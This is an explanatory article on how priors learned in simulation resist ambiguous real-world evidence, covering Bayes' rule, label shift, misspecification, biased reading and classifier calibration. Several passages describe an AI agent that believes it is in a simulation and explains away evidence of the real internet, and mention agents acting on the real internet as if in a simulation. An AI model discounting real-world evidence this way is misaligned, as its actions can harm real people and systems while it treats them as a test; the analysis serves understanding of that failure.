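# Prior beliefs learned in simulation and how they resist ambiguous real-world evidence

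## What a prior is and how simulated training creates one

Engineers often train a machine-learning system in a simulation, a computer model of the environment where it will later work. A robot can practise grasping in a physics engine, and an AI agent (a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions) can practise its tasks on a mock computer network. The system then brings expectations from training to its real work. A clear observation usually overrides these expectations, but a noisy or ambiguous one may not. In 2026, agents whose instructions described a simulation acted on the real internet. A few terms from statistics describe how expectations and observations combine, and they apply to both the robot and the agent.

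### Prior, evidence and posterior

In *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, written during the Second World War and typeset in 2015, Turing illustrates a prior with figures he calls "no doubt hopelessly inaccurate". Suppose that one man in five dies of heart failure. Two in three of those men die in bed, compared with one in four of the men who die of other causes. Before we know where a particular man died, the probability that heart failure killed him is one in five. This is the *prior*, the probability that a person or a system gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence at hand. If we then learn that he died in bed, the probability rises to two in five. This is the *posterior*, the probability after taking the evidence into account.

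How far the probability moves depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Here it is two thirds divided by one quarter, or about 2.7. The rule is simplest in odds, the probability of a hypothesis divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Multiplying prior odds of 1 to 4 by a likelihood ratio of 8/3 gives posterior odds of 2 to 3. This is Bayes' rule in odds form, which Turing called the factor principle. It separates the prior from the likelihood ratio, which people mix together in ordinary talk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) points out that people who disagree about how probable a hypothesis was at the outset can still agree about how strongly it predicts the data. A wrong conclusion can therefore come from a wrong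 prior or a wrong likelihood ratio, and it matters which of them is wrong.

Suppose we had learned instead that the man died on a Tuesday. Heart failure is presumably no more likely on one day than another, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the posterior is about the same as the prior. Or suppose a neighbour thinks, without being sure, that he died in bed. This is relevant, but we don't know how often the neighbour is right about such things, so we don't know what likelihood ratio to use. Both are examples of *ambiguous evidence*, meaning an observation whose likelihood ratio is near 1 or is itself uncertain. When evidence is ambiguous, the posterior depends mostly on the prior. In the extreme case, where the prior odds are zero, it depends entirely on the prior, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

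Turing openly based his own priors partly on guesswork and experience. Three intercepted messages each have V as the 17th letter and G as the 18th, and he wants to know whether a rule of the cipher requires this. Before looking at the messages, he puts the chance of such a rule at about 1 in 5,000,000, which he gets by multiplying a "complete guess" (1/500) by two somewhat firmer figures. He says better statistics would be possible but hardly worth the trouble, and that "the experience of the cryptographer itself forms a kind of statistics". A trained network's prior comes from its training data in much the same way as the cryptographer's comes from experience, but the network cannot explain how it arrived at that prior.

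### Why train in simulation at all

Training robots in simulation saves money and is safer. In *A Data-Efficient Framework for Training and Sim-to-Real Transfer of Navigation Policies* (2018), Bharadhwaj, Wang and colleagues noted that learning on a real robot is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, because robots often fail early in training. In the monograph *Physical AI* (2026), the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory adds that simulators are easy to reset. A simulator can stage a slipping grasp 1,000 times, or replay one starting position under different friction to see what changes the outcome, which no physical robot can do exactly.

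Factories have a different problem because the pictures they need do not exist yet. An imaginary plant that stamps metal brackets might want a camera to pick out the scratched ones. *Prior Availability in Industrial Visual Sim-to-Real* (Tao and Choi, 2026) describes the usual obstacles. Inspection may have to begin before the line has produced many parts, defects are rare because the manufacturer works hard to avoid them, and outlining each defect pixel by pixel is expensive. So the plant's engineers render the bracket's design file under many lamps and from many angles, draw scratches on some of the images, and train a network on the results. Every picture comes with a perfect label because the program that drew the scratch records which pixels it changed.

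Perfect labels are one feature of *instrumented training*, which means training in a controlled set-up with sensors, labels or state information that are missing in deployment. The renderer has the position of the lamp, the distance to every point on the metal and the exact outline of the scratch, while the camera on the line provides only a picture. *Physical AI* calls the extra data privileged information and recommends it for training as long as none of it leaks into the deployed system's inputs.

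The instruments also determine when an episode ends and what counts as success, which can harm training in ways that are easy to miss. A simulator that resets as soon as an object slips gives a robot no practice at recovering from a slip. A success test that checks only whether a plug has reached the right depth will pass plugs that would not hold in a real fixture. The bracket detector has a milder form of this problem, since its training included no cases in which the label itself was in doubt.

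Expectations learned in simulation are often good ones. According to *Physical AI*, walking robots trained entirely in simulation now routinely work on real ground without further training, though robots that handle objects usually need some real data. It also reports experiments with the rendering method SplatSim in which policies trained only on simulated images succeeded in 86.25% of real trials, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data. *SynSur* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates synthetic surface defects from a small set of real ones, and reports that its output was most useful as a supplement when real images were scarce. Some shortfall remains, however. The *sim-to-real gap* is the loss in performance or calibration when a system trained on simulated data is used on real data.

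### Where a trained network keeps its prior

The prior is easiest to see in the class frequencies. Suppose half of the rendered brackets are scratched, because the engineers wanted plenty of examples of each kind, but only one in a hundred is scratched on the real line. *MaxiMask and MaxiTrack* (2019), a paper on flaws in astronomical images, explains that a classifier trained perfectly with the usual loss function (cross-entropy, which penalises it for putting little probability on the right answer) outputs Bayesian posteriors. The prior in those posteriors is each class's share of the training set, provided that every example carries equal weight. So when the detector gives a picture a 90% chance of showing a scratch, that figure is correct if half of all brackets are scratched. On the real line, the chance for the same picture is about 8%.

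The range of conditions that the simulator covered created a second prior. If the engineers rendered only clean, matt metal, nothing in training prepared the network for an oily bracket. More pictures of the same kind would not help. Tao and Choi make the general point that a large amount of synthetic data does not necessarily cover a wide range of conditions. *Physical AI* reports an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which robots trained in one faithful digital copy of a real scene succeeded in that scene 25% of the time. Robots trained across loose variations on the scene, none of them an exact copy, succeeded 90% of the time. One plausible explanation is that training on the single copy created a very narrow prior, and the copy's small errors were enough to put the real scene outside it. This is only one result, but it is evidence against the assumption that the most accurate simulation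 must be the best one for training.

If the simulation included no examples of a situation, the effect resembles giving that situation prior odds of zero. However, a careful reasoner who met something outside all their hypotheses might say so, whereas a network whose only outputs are "scratched" and "clean" must divide its probability between them, however strange the image.

The last place a prior can be found is in how a model gets from observations to conclusions, which is harder to see. Training rewards a particular way of doing this, and the model keeps using it after the rewards stop. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, in its chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars on images from a game engine. The detector worked very well on other images from the engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine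 had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the network had learned to detect that texture. *Physical AI* describes a related fault in models that predict the results of a robot's actions. Engineers usually train these models on recordings of successful demonstrations, so the training data contains few failures and the models tend to predict that whatever the robot tries will work.

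In terms of Bayes' rule, the roadside network's error was in the likelihood ratio. It overestimated how strongly a certain texture indicates a roadside, because the texture was near-conclusive evidence in the game engine but weak evidence outside it. This can also be called a prior, one about what signs mean, because the network held it before the real observation arrived. Correcting the class frequencies would not fix the error, since the network's estimate of how common roadsides are may already have been sensible.

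A network need not represent any of these priors as a number. *Physical AI* notes that an engineer can usually trace an error in a hand-written physics engine to a parameter, a missing mechanism or a setting, whereas a learned model's error is spread across its weights, the many numbers that training adjusts. An engineer could not, for example, look inside the bracket detector and find an entry that reads "scratched: 0.5". To learn what prior a network holds, one generally has to change its inputs and see how its answers change.

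### How the factory can differ from the renderings

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. If the detector is calibrated, nine in ten of the brackets to which it gives a 90% chance of a scratch have one. Sipka, Sulc and Matas (2021) note in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* that common image networks tend to be over-confident because they fit their training set too closely. But even a network without that fault is calibrated only for a particular population. The detector that was calibrated on the rendered brackets is far too confident about scratches on the line, even though nobody made a mistake in training it.

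The classifier made errors because of *label shift*, in which the classes become more or less common while each class looks the same as before. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) uses the older name, prior probability shift, and states the condition as q(y) ≠ p(y) while q(x|y) = p(x|y), where the bar means "given". In this example, p is the probability in training, q is the probability in the factory, x is the picture, and y is its label.

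*Covariate shift* is a change in the inputs that leaves the relation from input to label the same, so q(x) ≠ p(x) but q(y|x) = p(y|x). For example, a new lamp might make all the pictures darker without changing the correct label for any given picture.

The relation between input and label can also change, which is called *concept shift*. If the customer tightens the contract, hairline marks that used to pass become defects, even though the brackets look exactly as they did last month. New pictures alone can't reveal this change, so detecting it requires new labels. Dive into Deep Learning gives the extreme case, in which every cat becomes a dog overnight and the photographs stay the same.

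*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) uses cause and effect to choose between these kinds of shift. Label shift suits problems in which the label produces the input, as diseases produce symptoms and objects produce sensory observations. A scratch produces a mark in the picture, so label shift is the natural first guess for the move from renderings to real brackets. But a drawn scratch never looks quite like a real one, so q(x|y) changes too, and label shift alone cannot fully describe the move.

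When every picture fully determines its label, a change in how common scratches are does not change the correct label for any picture. Dive into Deep Learning notes that label shift and covariate shift can hold at once in such a case. When a bright line could be a scratch or a reflection, the correct probability that it is a scratch depends on how common scratches are, and falls when they become rarer. A wrong class frequency therefore does harm mainly on ambiguous pictures.

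The last term, *misspecification*, means that no setting of the model or simulator reproduces the real data. *Physical AI* distinguishes a simulator with a wrong parameter from one that lacks a mechanism. If the rendered lamp is too bright, the engineers can turn it down. But if real brackets carry a film of oil and the renderer cannot draw oil, no lamp adjustment will produce the right picture. Turing noticed the same problem in his own calculation. His three messages brought the odds on the VG rule to about 60 to 1, but he immediately warned that the argument was "to some extent fallacious" because it allowed only two possibilities, a permanent rule or wholly random letters. The rule might have held for that day only, or VG might have stood for a common pair such as TH. Bayes' rule divides belief only among the hypotheses included in the calculation, and it does not detect when the true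 one is missing.

Suppose the engineers have corrected the detector for the rarity of scratches. A bracket comes down the line with a faint bright streak across it, and the detector passes it as clean. That may well be right, since scratches are rare, reflections are common, and rejecting every streak would scrap many good brackets. But it may be wrong because a worn die now scratches one bracket in three, while the detector still uses a rate of one in a hundred. Or the rate could be accurate, but the renderer drew scratches too crisply in training, so the network classifies real scratches with soft edges as reflections. In all three cases, the detector marks the bracket clean with high confidence. When should a prior learned in simulation outweigh a real observation?

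## Calculating how much evidence a strong prior needs

Whether a prior should outweigh an observation depends on the prior odds and the likelihood ratio, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose the engineers at the bracket plant put the odds at 999 to 1 that the stamping die is sound rather than worn. Then a bracket arrives with a bright streak, and streaks are twice as common from a worn die. The odds fall to about 500 to 1, so the engineers are right to carry on. But likelihood ratios multiply. Ten streaks in a row give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which brings the odds to roughly even, and another ten would make it about 1,000 to 1 that the die is worn. The number of clues it takes to reach even odds is

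n = log(prior odds) ÷ log(likelihood ratio), rounded up.

Stronger evidence reduces the number of observations needed. Suppose the plant has a gauge that reads "worn" 90% of the time when the die is worn and 10% of the time when the die is sound. A "worn" reading then has a likelihood ratio of 9. Three in a row multiply the odds by 729, which leaves them just short of even, and a fourth raises them to about 6.6 to 1 that the die is worn.

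Now suppose a loose cable flips 40% of the readings at random. With a worn die, the display shows "worn" if the gauge is right and the reading isn't flipped, or if the gauge is wrong and the reading is flipped. The chance of that is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. With a sound die, it is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.42. The ratio drops to 0.58/0.42, about 1.38, so it now takes 22 "worn" readings in a row to reach even odds.

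Unbroken runs are rare with a cable like that. Each "sound" reading cancels one "worn" reading, so the engineers need 22 more "worn" readings than "sound" ones. If the die is worn, "worn" readings outnumber "sound" readings by an average of only 16 in every hundred, so reaching a lead of 22 takes about 138 readings on average. With a good cable, the engineers need a lead of four, which takes about five readings on average.

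The stubborn engineer is right in this case. A colleague who did not know about the cable would treat each reading as shifting the odds by a factor of 9, and would declare the die worn as soon as the "worn" readings outnumbered the others by four. Even with a sound die, that would eventually happen in more than a quarter of cases.

### When clues share a cause

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the clues are independent, meaning that once we know the state of the die, one reading doesn't help us predict the next. Suppose the gauge sticks, so that 80% of the time its second reading repeats the first, and otherwise it takes a fresh reading. Two "worn" readings then have a probability of 0.9 × 0.98 if the die is worn and 0.1 × 0.82 if it is sound, a ratio of about 10.8. Two independent readings would give a ratio of 81. The second reading from the sticking gauge multiplies the first reading's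 ratio of 9 by only about 1.2.

A shared cause can also limit how much evidence repeated observations provide. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that the inspection lamp has slipped and now puts a streak on every bracket, whatever the state of the die. An unbroken run of streaks, however long, then has a probability of at least 1 in 100 even if the die is sound, so its likelihood ratio can never exceed 100. A thousand streaks in a row would still leave the odds at about 10 to 1 that the die is sound. To shift the odds further, the engineers need evidence that doesn't depend on the lamp, such as how the metal feels under a fingernail.

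People often mistake correlated observations for independent ones. In lecture slides on learning, the economist Fudenberg (2024) gives the mistaken belief that outcomes are independent as an example of a misspecified model. A robot with one camera can make the same error if it counts a thousand frames taken through one dirty lens as a thousand separate pieces of evidence, when they are much closer to one.

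These examples all concern a single yes-or-no question. When a model has many unknown quantities, all of them have to be estimated from the same data. The statistician Freedman warned in 1999 that data swamp the prior only when the sample is large relative to the number of parameters.

### Beliefs that no amount of evidence corrects

Odds of a million to one against a hypothesis take 20 clues with a likelihood ratio of 2 to overcome, and odds of a billion to one take only 30. Enough evidence can overcome any prior except one of exactly zero. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, make the general point that if the prior places all its probability on a set of models that excludes the truth, so does the posterior, however much data arrive. For example, a simulator that draws friction values only between 0.4 and 0.8 gives a floor with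 friction 0.9 a prior of zero.

Evidence can also fail to shift a prior because the agent revises the rival hypothesis to fit it. Suppose an agent starts with odds of 999 to 1 that the network around it is a simulation. It expects a simulation to be crude, with only one page in a hundred looking as convincing as a page on the real internet. Each convincing page then has a likelihood ratio of about 100 in favour of the real internet, and two of them bring the odds to about 10 to 1 that the network is real. But suppose that after seeing the first convincing page, the agent decides it must be in an elaborate simulation that would produce such pages 99% of the time. The ratio is now about 1.01, and the agent needs 688 pages instead of two to conclude that the network is more likely real than simulated. If the imagined simulation copies the internet perfectly, the ratio is exactly 1 and no number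 of pages will change the odds.

Elaborate simulations are possible, so an agent can reasonably consider that it is in one, but it would be wrong to give that hypothesis the full prior odds of 999 to 1. Those odds covered simulations of every kind, and presumably most of the 999 belonged to crude ones. If elaborate simulations had one hundredth of it, the prior odds between an elaborate simulation and the real internet were about 10 to 1, and they are still about 10 to 1 after convincing pages have ruled out the crude kind. A single good clue could overturn those odds, provided that it is more likely to appear on the real internet than in an elaborate simulation.

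People stretch theories in the same way. In *First Impressions Matter*, Rabin and Schrag (1999) retell a story of Karl Popper's. In 1919, Popper told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it at once, without having seen the child, and attributed his confidence to his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that this new case had presumably made the experience thousand-and-one-fold. If Adler could have explained any case, then explaining this one had a likelihood ratio of 1, and the same was quite possibly true of the other thousand.

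Misspecification is harder to notice because learning appears to go well. Suppose the plant's monitoring program considers only two scratch rates, 1 in 100 and 1 in 2, when the worn die is scratching 1 bracket in 3. Every scratched bracket multiplies the odds in favour of 1 in 2 by 50, and every clean bracket roughly halves them. Over three typical brackets, one scratched and two clean, the odds grow nearly thirteenfold. Even if the program began at 999 to 1 for the lower rate, after about 30 brackets in the same proportions the odds would be more than a hundred million to one in favour of the false rate of 1 in 2.

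It has settled on the less bad of its two options. The measure of badness is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the average, over data from the true process, of the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the truth and the model:

D(p₀‖p) = average of log [p₀(x) / p(x)]

Here p₀ is the true process and p is the model. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.06 for the rate of 1 in 2 and about 0.91 for the rate of 1 in 100. Kleijn and van der Vaart prove that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates around the available model with the smallest divergence, and they derive how fast this happens.

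Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that the posterior ends up confined to a set that may contain several models, and that it may never settle down within that set. For example, if the true scratch rate is 1 in 2 and the program allows only 1 in 4 and 3 in 4, each scratched bracket multiplies the odds in favor of 3 in 4 by three, and each clean one divides them by three. The two rates are equally wrong, but after 100 brackets one kind of bracket will typically outnumber the other by about ten, which gives odds of about 59,000 to 1. Chance determines which rate the odds favor, and they may later favor the other just as strongly.

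A model's estimate can converge on the right value while its error bars stay the wrong width. *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) gives the example of a model that assumes measurements have a standard deviation of 1. Its estimate converges on the true average even when that assumption is wrong. But if the true standard deviation is 3, an interval labelled 95% contains the true average only about 49% of the time, however large the sample.

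In such cases, it may help a learner to update less on each observation than Bayes' rule prescribes. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) identifies a way in which this conservative updating may be an advantage in Berk's setting. This is some defence of stubbornness, but only for a learner whose list of hypotheses is wrong to begin with.

### The shape of the prior

So far the prior has been a single number for each hypothesis. When the unknown is a quantity, such as a position or a weight, the prior is a curve. The far ends of that curve determine what happens when the evidence strongly conflicts with the prior.

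Suppose a robot's training leads it to expect an object at position 0, but its sensor puts the object at 10. If the prior and the sensor error are both normal (bell-shaped) distributions with a standard deviation of 1, Bayes' rule gives a normal posterior centred on 5, the average of the two positions, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. But 5 is five standard deviations from both the expected position and the sensor reading. The robot therefore reaches with some confidence for a place where the object is unlikely to be, whether the training or the sensor was right. The disagreement doesn't widen the posterior, which would have the same standard deviation if the sensor had read 0.1.

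The estimate stays in the middle because a bell curve falls so quickly away from its center. Moving the estimate from 5 to 10 improves the fit to the sensor reading by a factor of about 270,000, but it lowers the normal prior by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁶. A Cauchy prior has a similar hump at 0 but much heavier tails, so it falls only by a factor of about 4 between 5 and 10. The improvement in fit easily outweighs that drop, and the most probable position moves to about 9.8.

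If the sensor model has the heavy tails instead, the result reverses. The model allows for occasional wild readings, so the robot treats the 10 as a glitch and stays near 0. *Robustness to outliers in location–scale parameter model using log-regularly varying distributions* (2015) states that conflicts between sources are usually resolved in favour of the source with the lightest tails. When both sources have heavy tails, the posterior in this example has two humps, one near 0 and one near 10, which is arguably the most accurate answer available.

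Bruno de Finetti first described this behaviour. According to *Simple proof of robustness for Bayesian heavy-tailed linear regression models* (2025), Dawid in 1973 and O'Hagan in 1979 were the first to analyse it, and both dealt with the simple case of a single unknown location, like that of the robot's object. Later authors extended the theory to unknown scales and to regression. But O'Hagan and Pericchi concede in their 2012 review, *Bayesian heavy-tailed models and conflict resolution*, that the proofs fall far short of covering models as complex as the ones people routinely use. A designer therefore cannot assume that one heavy-tailed curve in a large system will make the whole system favour the data over its prior.

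There is still a good argument for giving a prior learned in a simulator heavy tails. Fúquene, Cook and Pericchi make this argument for clinical trials, where researchers want to use earlier results without biasing the new trial. People often know a lot about the centre and spread of a quantity but very little about its tails, and the answer depends on the tails when the prior and the sample conflict. They suggest that the standard light-tailed priors "may be called 'dogmatic'", because these priors keep their influence on the result in a conflict where a heavy-tailed prior would lose it. The argument seems to apply well to simulators, because engineers can usually defend the typical friction value they chose, but hardly anyone could defend the claim that a value ten standard deviations away is 10²² times less likely.

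Heavy tails settle a conflict without reporting that it happened, which is one reason why statisticians also use separate tests for prior-data conflict.

### Reading the evidence through the prior

In all these cases, the reasoner took each observation without reinterpreting it and then combined it with the prior, well or badly. *Biased reading* is interpreting an observation to fit a conclusion one already holds or wants, which changes the evidence before the reasoner applies Bayes' rule.

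The economists Rabin and Schrag built a simple model of confirmation bias. A person starts out thinking hypotheses A and B equally likely, then receives a series of independent signals, each of which points to the truth with a probability θ greater than one half. The person correctly reads every signal that agrees with their current belief, but misreads each signal that disagrees as agreeing with probability q. They do not know they do this, and otherwise they follow Bayes' rule perfectly.

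Such a person is overconfident on average, and even unlimited evidence may not help. Suppose B is true, three signals in four point to the truth (θ = 0.75), and the person misreads half of the signals that disagree with their current belief (q = 0.5). If an unlucky start leads them to believe A, a quarter of the later signals favour A, and they misread half of the three quarters that favour B, or 37.5% of the total. So 62.5% of what they see appears to support the false hypothesis, and on average their confidence in it grows. Rabin and Schrag calculate that about 13% of people in this position end up permanently certain of the wrong answer. This can happen whenever q is greater than 1 − 1/(2θ), which is one third here. Below that value, the person always ends up believing the truth if they see enough evidence.

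Weak signals and a wrong prior make a permanent error much more likely. In another of their examples, each signal is right only 55.1% of the time, and the person misreads a third of the signals that disagree with what they currently believe. If they start out 60% confident in the wrong hypothesis, the chance that they never give it up is nearly 80%. A 60% prior is mild, and someone who read the same evidence correctly would almost certainly abandon the wrong hypothesis eventually.

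People in the model do better than these figures suggest, since their best guess is still right more often than not. The model is also crude, because the rate of misreading is the same whether a person is nearly certain or barely leaning, which Rabin and Schrag admit is unrealistic. They also chose q without explaining why anyone would misread a signal.

Fryer, Harms and Jackson (2019), in *Updating Beliefs when Evidence is Open to Interpretation*, offer a reason why priors resist ambiguous evidence. In their model, a person receives both clear and ambiguous signals and has to interpret each one as it arrives. They read an ambiguous signal as favouring whichever hypothesis they currently think more likely, then store that interpretation and forget that the signal was ambiguous.

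Fryer and colleagues illustrate the effect with a sequence of twelve dates. Clear signals are right two times in three, so each one doubles or halves the odds of A. Ambiguous signals are equally common under both hypotheses, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and they should not change the odds. Two people see the same sequence, one starting at 75% for A and the other at 25%. The table leaves out the two dates on which no signal arrived.

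| Signal | First person stores | Belief in A (from 75%) | Second person stores | Belief in A (from 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear, for A | A | 86% | A | 40% |
| ambiguous | A | 92% | B | 25% |
| ambiguous | A | 96% | B | 14% |
| clear, for B | B | 92% | B | 8% |
| clear, for A | A | 96% | A | 14% |
| ambiguous | A | 98% | B | 8% |
| clear, for A | A | 99.0% | A | 14% |
| ambiguous | A | 99.5% | B | 8% |
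| ambiguous | A | 99.7% | B | 4% |
| clear, for B | B | 99.5% | B | 2% |

In the second row, the first person counts their prior twice. They are 86% confident in A when an ambiguous signal arrives, and they use that confidence to guess that the signal probably favours A. The guess is fair, but they then double the odds on A as though the signal had been clear. Only their own belief pointed to A, and the odds already included it.

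Without the ambiguous signals, the sequence has three clear signals for A and two for B, a net gain of one for A. The first person should have finished at 86% and the second at 40%, so both should have moved towards A and ended slightly closer together than they started. Instead they finish at 99.5% and 2%.

Fryer and colleagues find that people who always interpret ambiguous signals according to their current beliefs can become permanently polarized once the ambiguous share of signals exceeds (p − ½)/p, where p is the chance that a clear signal is right. This is the same threshold as Rabin and Schrag's 1 − 1/(2θ), with p in place of θ. If clear signals are right two times in three, the threshold is one quarter, so people can become permanently polarized even when most signals are clear.

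In a version where signals are measurements on a scale, the error never disappears. If the prior and each measurement are equally precise, a correct reasoner gives the prior a weight that shrinks towards zero as measurements accumulate. A person who pulls each measurement towards their current belief before averaging it in permanently leaves half the weight on the prior.

It is often reasonable to interpret an ambiguous signal using one's prior. Someone who must act immediately has nothing better to go on, and Fryer and colleagues prove that this rule is close to optimal for a person who cares mostly about the short run. The harm comes from storing the interpretation as if it were an observation. In Rabin and Schrag's example, a teacher marking an unclear exam answer can reasonably let the student's earlier work influence the mark, but is mistaken to then count the mark as new evidence of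 the student's ability. A language-model agent could easily make the same mistake if it wrote "sandbox artefact" in its working notes beside an odd web page and later consulted the notes instead of the page.

To test whether people behave this way, Fryer and colleagues asked 608 online participants for their beliefs about climate change and the death penalty, before and after they read and rated six research summaries on each topic. Ratings differed by 0.8 standard deviations between participants at opposite extremes of prior belief. More than half of the participants moved further from the average belief on at least one topic. The spread of beliefs widened clearly on climate change but not on the death penalty, so the evidence for polarization is mixed. The difference in ratings does not by itself show error, because a correct reasoner would also interpret an unclear summary in light of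 their prior beliefs.

### When stubbornness is rational

Two people may both be reasoning correctly even if seeing the same data makes them disagree more. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, illustrate this with an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Two passers-by both correctly see that white is winning. One thinks Smith is playing white and concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while the other thinks Jones is playing white and concludes that Jones is.

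Their medical example works the same way. A patient has either disease 1 or disease 2, and a test shows high cholesterol. Suppose the probability of high cholesterol is 80% if the patient has disease 1 and low blood sugar, or disease 2 and high blood sugar, and 20% otherwise. A doctor who is 90% sure the patient's blood sugar is low gets a likelihood ratio of 0.74/0.26, or about 2.8, in favour of disease 1. A doctor who is 90% sure it is high gets the same ratio in favour of disease 2, even though the two agree completely on how the diseases and the test work.

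Jern and colleagues prove that two people who agree on how a hypothesis produces the data must update in the same direction if their background beliefs concern factors that affect the data only through the hypothesis. If another factor also affects the data directly, as blood sugar does here, they can properly update in opposite directions.

This weakens some of the classic evidence for biased reading. In the best-known experiment (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979), supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same pair of conflicting studies, and both groups became surer of their views. Jern and colleagues point out that this could be rational if the participants suspected researchers of finding what they already believed, and thought that most experts disagreed with them. A 1983 experiment by Darley and Gross, which Rabin and Schrag describe, is harder to explain this way because its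 groups did not differ to begin with. Students who had seen a girl in a prosperous suburb estimated her reading level at grade 4.29, and those who had seen her in a poor neighbourhood estimated it at 3.90. Other students from each group also watched the same video of her answering questions with mixed success, and their estimates were further apart, at 4.67 and 3.71.

Fryer and colleagues acknowledge that no experiment of this sort can be conclusive. Any change of mind can count as correct Bayesian updating given a rich enough set of background beliefs, so the claim that people are secretly rational can be made to fit any result.

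A sharper test is whether a person can predict which way the evidence will move their belief. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst points out that on standard Bayesian assumptions predictable polarization is always irrational, whatever the background beliefs, though he goes on to reject those assumptions and defend some predictable polarization. A correct reasoner's current belief must equal the average of the beliefs they might hold after looking, weighted by how likely each result is. If they knew that the evidence would raise their belief, they should have raised it already. The first doctor passes this test, since high cholesterol would strengthen the diagnosis of disease 1 and a normal result would weaken it. The first person in the table fails it, because they are at 86% after the first signal and an ambiguous second signal can only raise their belief.

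## Measuring the sim-to-real gap of a classifier

The calculations so far assumed that the likelihood ratios were known, but the engineers at the bracket plant don't know theirs. Their detector gives every picture a probability, but they can't tell from that number alone whether real scratches look enough like the drawn ones. To find out, they have to run the detector on real brackets whose condition they already know and on renderings they kept out of training, then compare the results.

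### Comparing simulated and real results

Collecting the real test set takes the most work. Only one bracket in a hundred is scratched, so a random sample would need about 20,000 brackets to include 200 scratched ones. The engineers can instead take 800 clean brackets at random and save up 200 scratched ones over several weeks, provided they remember that scratched brackets are much rarer on the line than in this test set. Someone should label each bracket by examining the metal itself, because a person who labels from the picture may mistake a reflection for a scratch, just as the detector might.

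The engineers then draw up a *confusion matrix*, which counts how many items of each true class the classifier assigned to each class. Suppose that on 1,000 renderings, the detector rejects 480 of the 500 scratched brackets and 10 of the 500 clean ones. On 1,000 real pictures, it rejects 150 of the 200 scratched brackets and 40 of the 800 clean ones. Accuracy falls only from 97% to 91%, but it is a poor guide here because 1% of the brackets on the line are scratched, so a detector that passed every bracket would be right 99% of the time. The matrix is more informative once the engineers weight its counts to match the share of scratched brackets on the line.

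| Test pictures | Scratched brackets rejected | Clean brackets rejected | Rejected brackets that are really scratched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered, half scratched | 96% | 2% | 98% |
| Rendered, weighted to 1 in 100 scratched | 96% | 2% | 33% |
| Real, weighted to 1 in 100 scratched | 75% | 5% | 13% |

The middle row can be calculated without new pictures. If the move to the factory were pure label shift, the real brackets would give the same figures as the renderings in the first two columns, because each class would look the same. The figures differ, so the appearance of the brackets has changed as well. In the last column, the rarity of scratches alone lowers the share of justified rejections from 98% to 33%, and the change in appearance lowers it further to 13%.

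The third comparison is calibration. The usual measure is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The engineers sort the pictures into bins by the detector's confidence in its answer, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and average the differences:

ECE = sum over bins of (pictures in bin ÷ all pictures) × |accuracy − confidence|

Suppose the detector is about 99% confident on 800 of the real pictures and right on 95% of them, and about 85% confident on the other 200 and right on 75%. The ECE is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10, or 5.2 percentage points. As with the confusion matrix, the engineers have to weight the pictures to get the figure for the line.

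Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, point out that a classifier can get a perfect ECE by reporting the overall class frequencies for every picture, which would make it calibrated but useless. They therefore also use the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes. A classifier can't improve its Brier score by discarding useful information about the picture. ECE also ignores the sign of each difference between confidence and accuracy, so it doesn't distinguish an over-confident classifier from an under-confident one.

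### From renderings to photographs

Peng, Usman and colleagues (2017) made this kind of comparison on a large scale in *VisDA*. They rendered 152,397 labelled images from 1,907 three-dimensional models of objects in 12 categories, such as cars, horses and knives, using 20 camera angles and four light directions. For the real images, they cropped 55,388 objects out of photographs in the COCO dataset. Their basic classifier was AlexNet, an early image network that had learned from ordinary photographs before they trained it on the new task.

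After training on renderings, AlexNet classified 99.92% of other renderings correctly, but only 28.12% of the photographs. When trained on COCO photographs instead, it classified 87.26% of other COCO photographs correctly. This suggests that about 13 points of the 72-point drop occurred because photographs of cluttered scenes are harder to classify, even for a network trained on them, and that the other 59 came from training on renderings.

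These figures are averages over categories with very different results. The network recognised 64.4% of the trains and 52.2% of the cars, but only 3.9% of the trucks, 3.7% of the bicycles and 2.9% of the people. Random guessing among 12 categories would get about 8%. The network did worse than that on trucks, bicycles and people, so it must regularly mistake them for other categories, and the confusion matrix would show which ones.

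The 99.92% may also overstate how well the network recognizes new objects. Each model has about 80 renderings, so if Peng and colleagues divided the pictures at random, nearly every test rendering showed an object that also appeared in training from another angle. The bracket engineers can avoid this by testing on renderings of design files that were not used in training.

Larger networks do somewhat better. *Generate To Adapt*, also from 2017, reports accuracy on the same photographs for three sizes of a later design, again trained only on the renderings: 35.3% for 18 layers, 40.2% for 50 and 44.5% for 152. That is a real improvement on AlexNet, but even the largest network gets more than half of the photographs wrong.

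Many current classifiers start from a model such as CLIP, which learned from a very large collection of images paired with text. CLIP turns a picture into a list of numbers, does the same for a written description of each class, and picks the class whose numbers match the picture's best. *Domain Recentering and Confidence-Weighted Prior Calibration for Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that when pictures differ from those in CLIP's training, their numbers can shift while the numbers for the descriptions stay fixed. The two then match less well, and accuracy drops.

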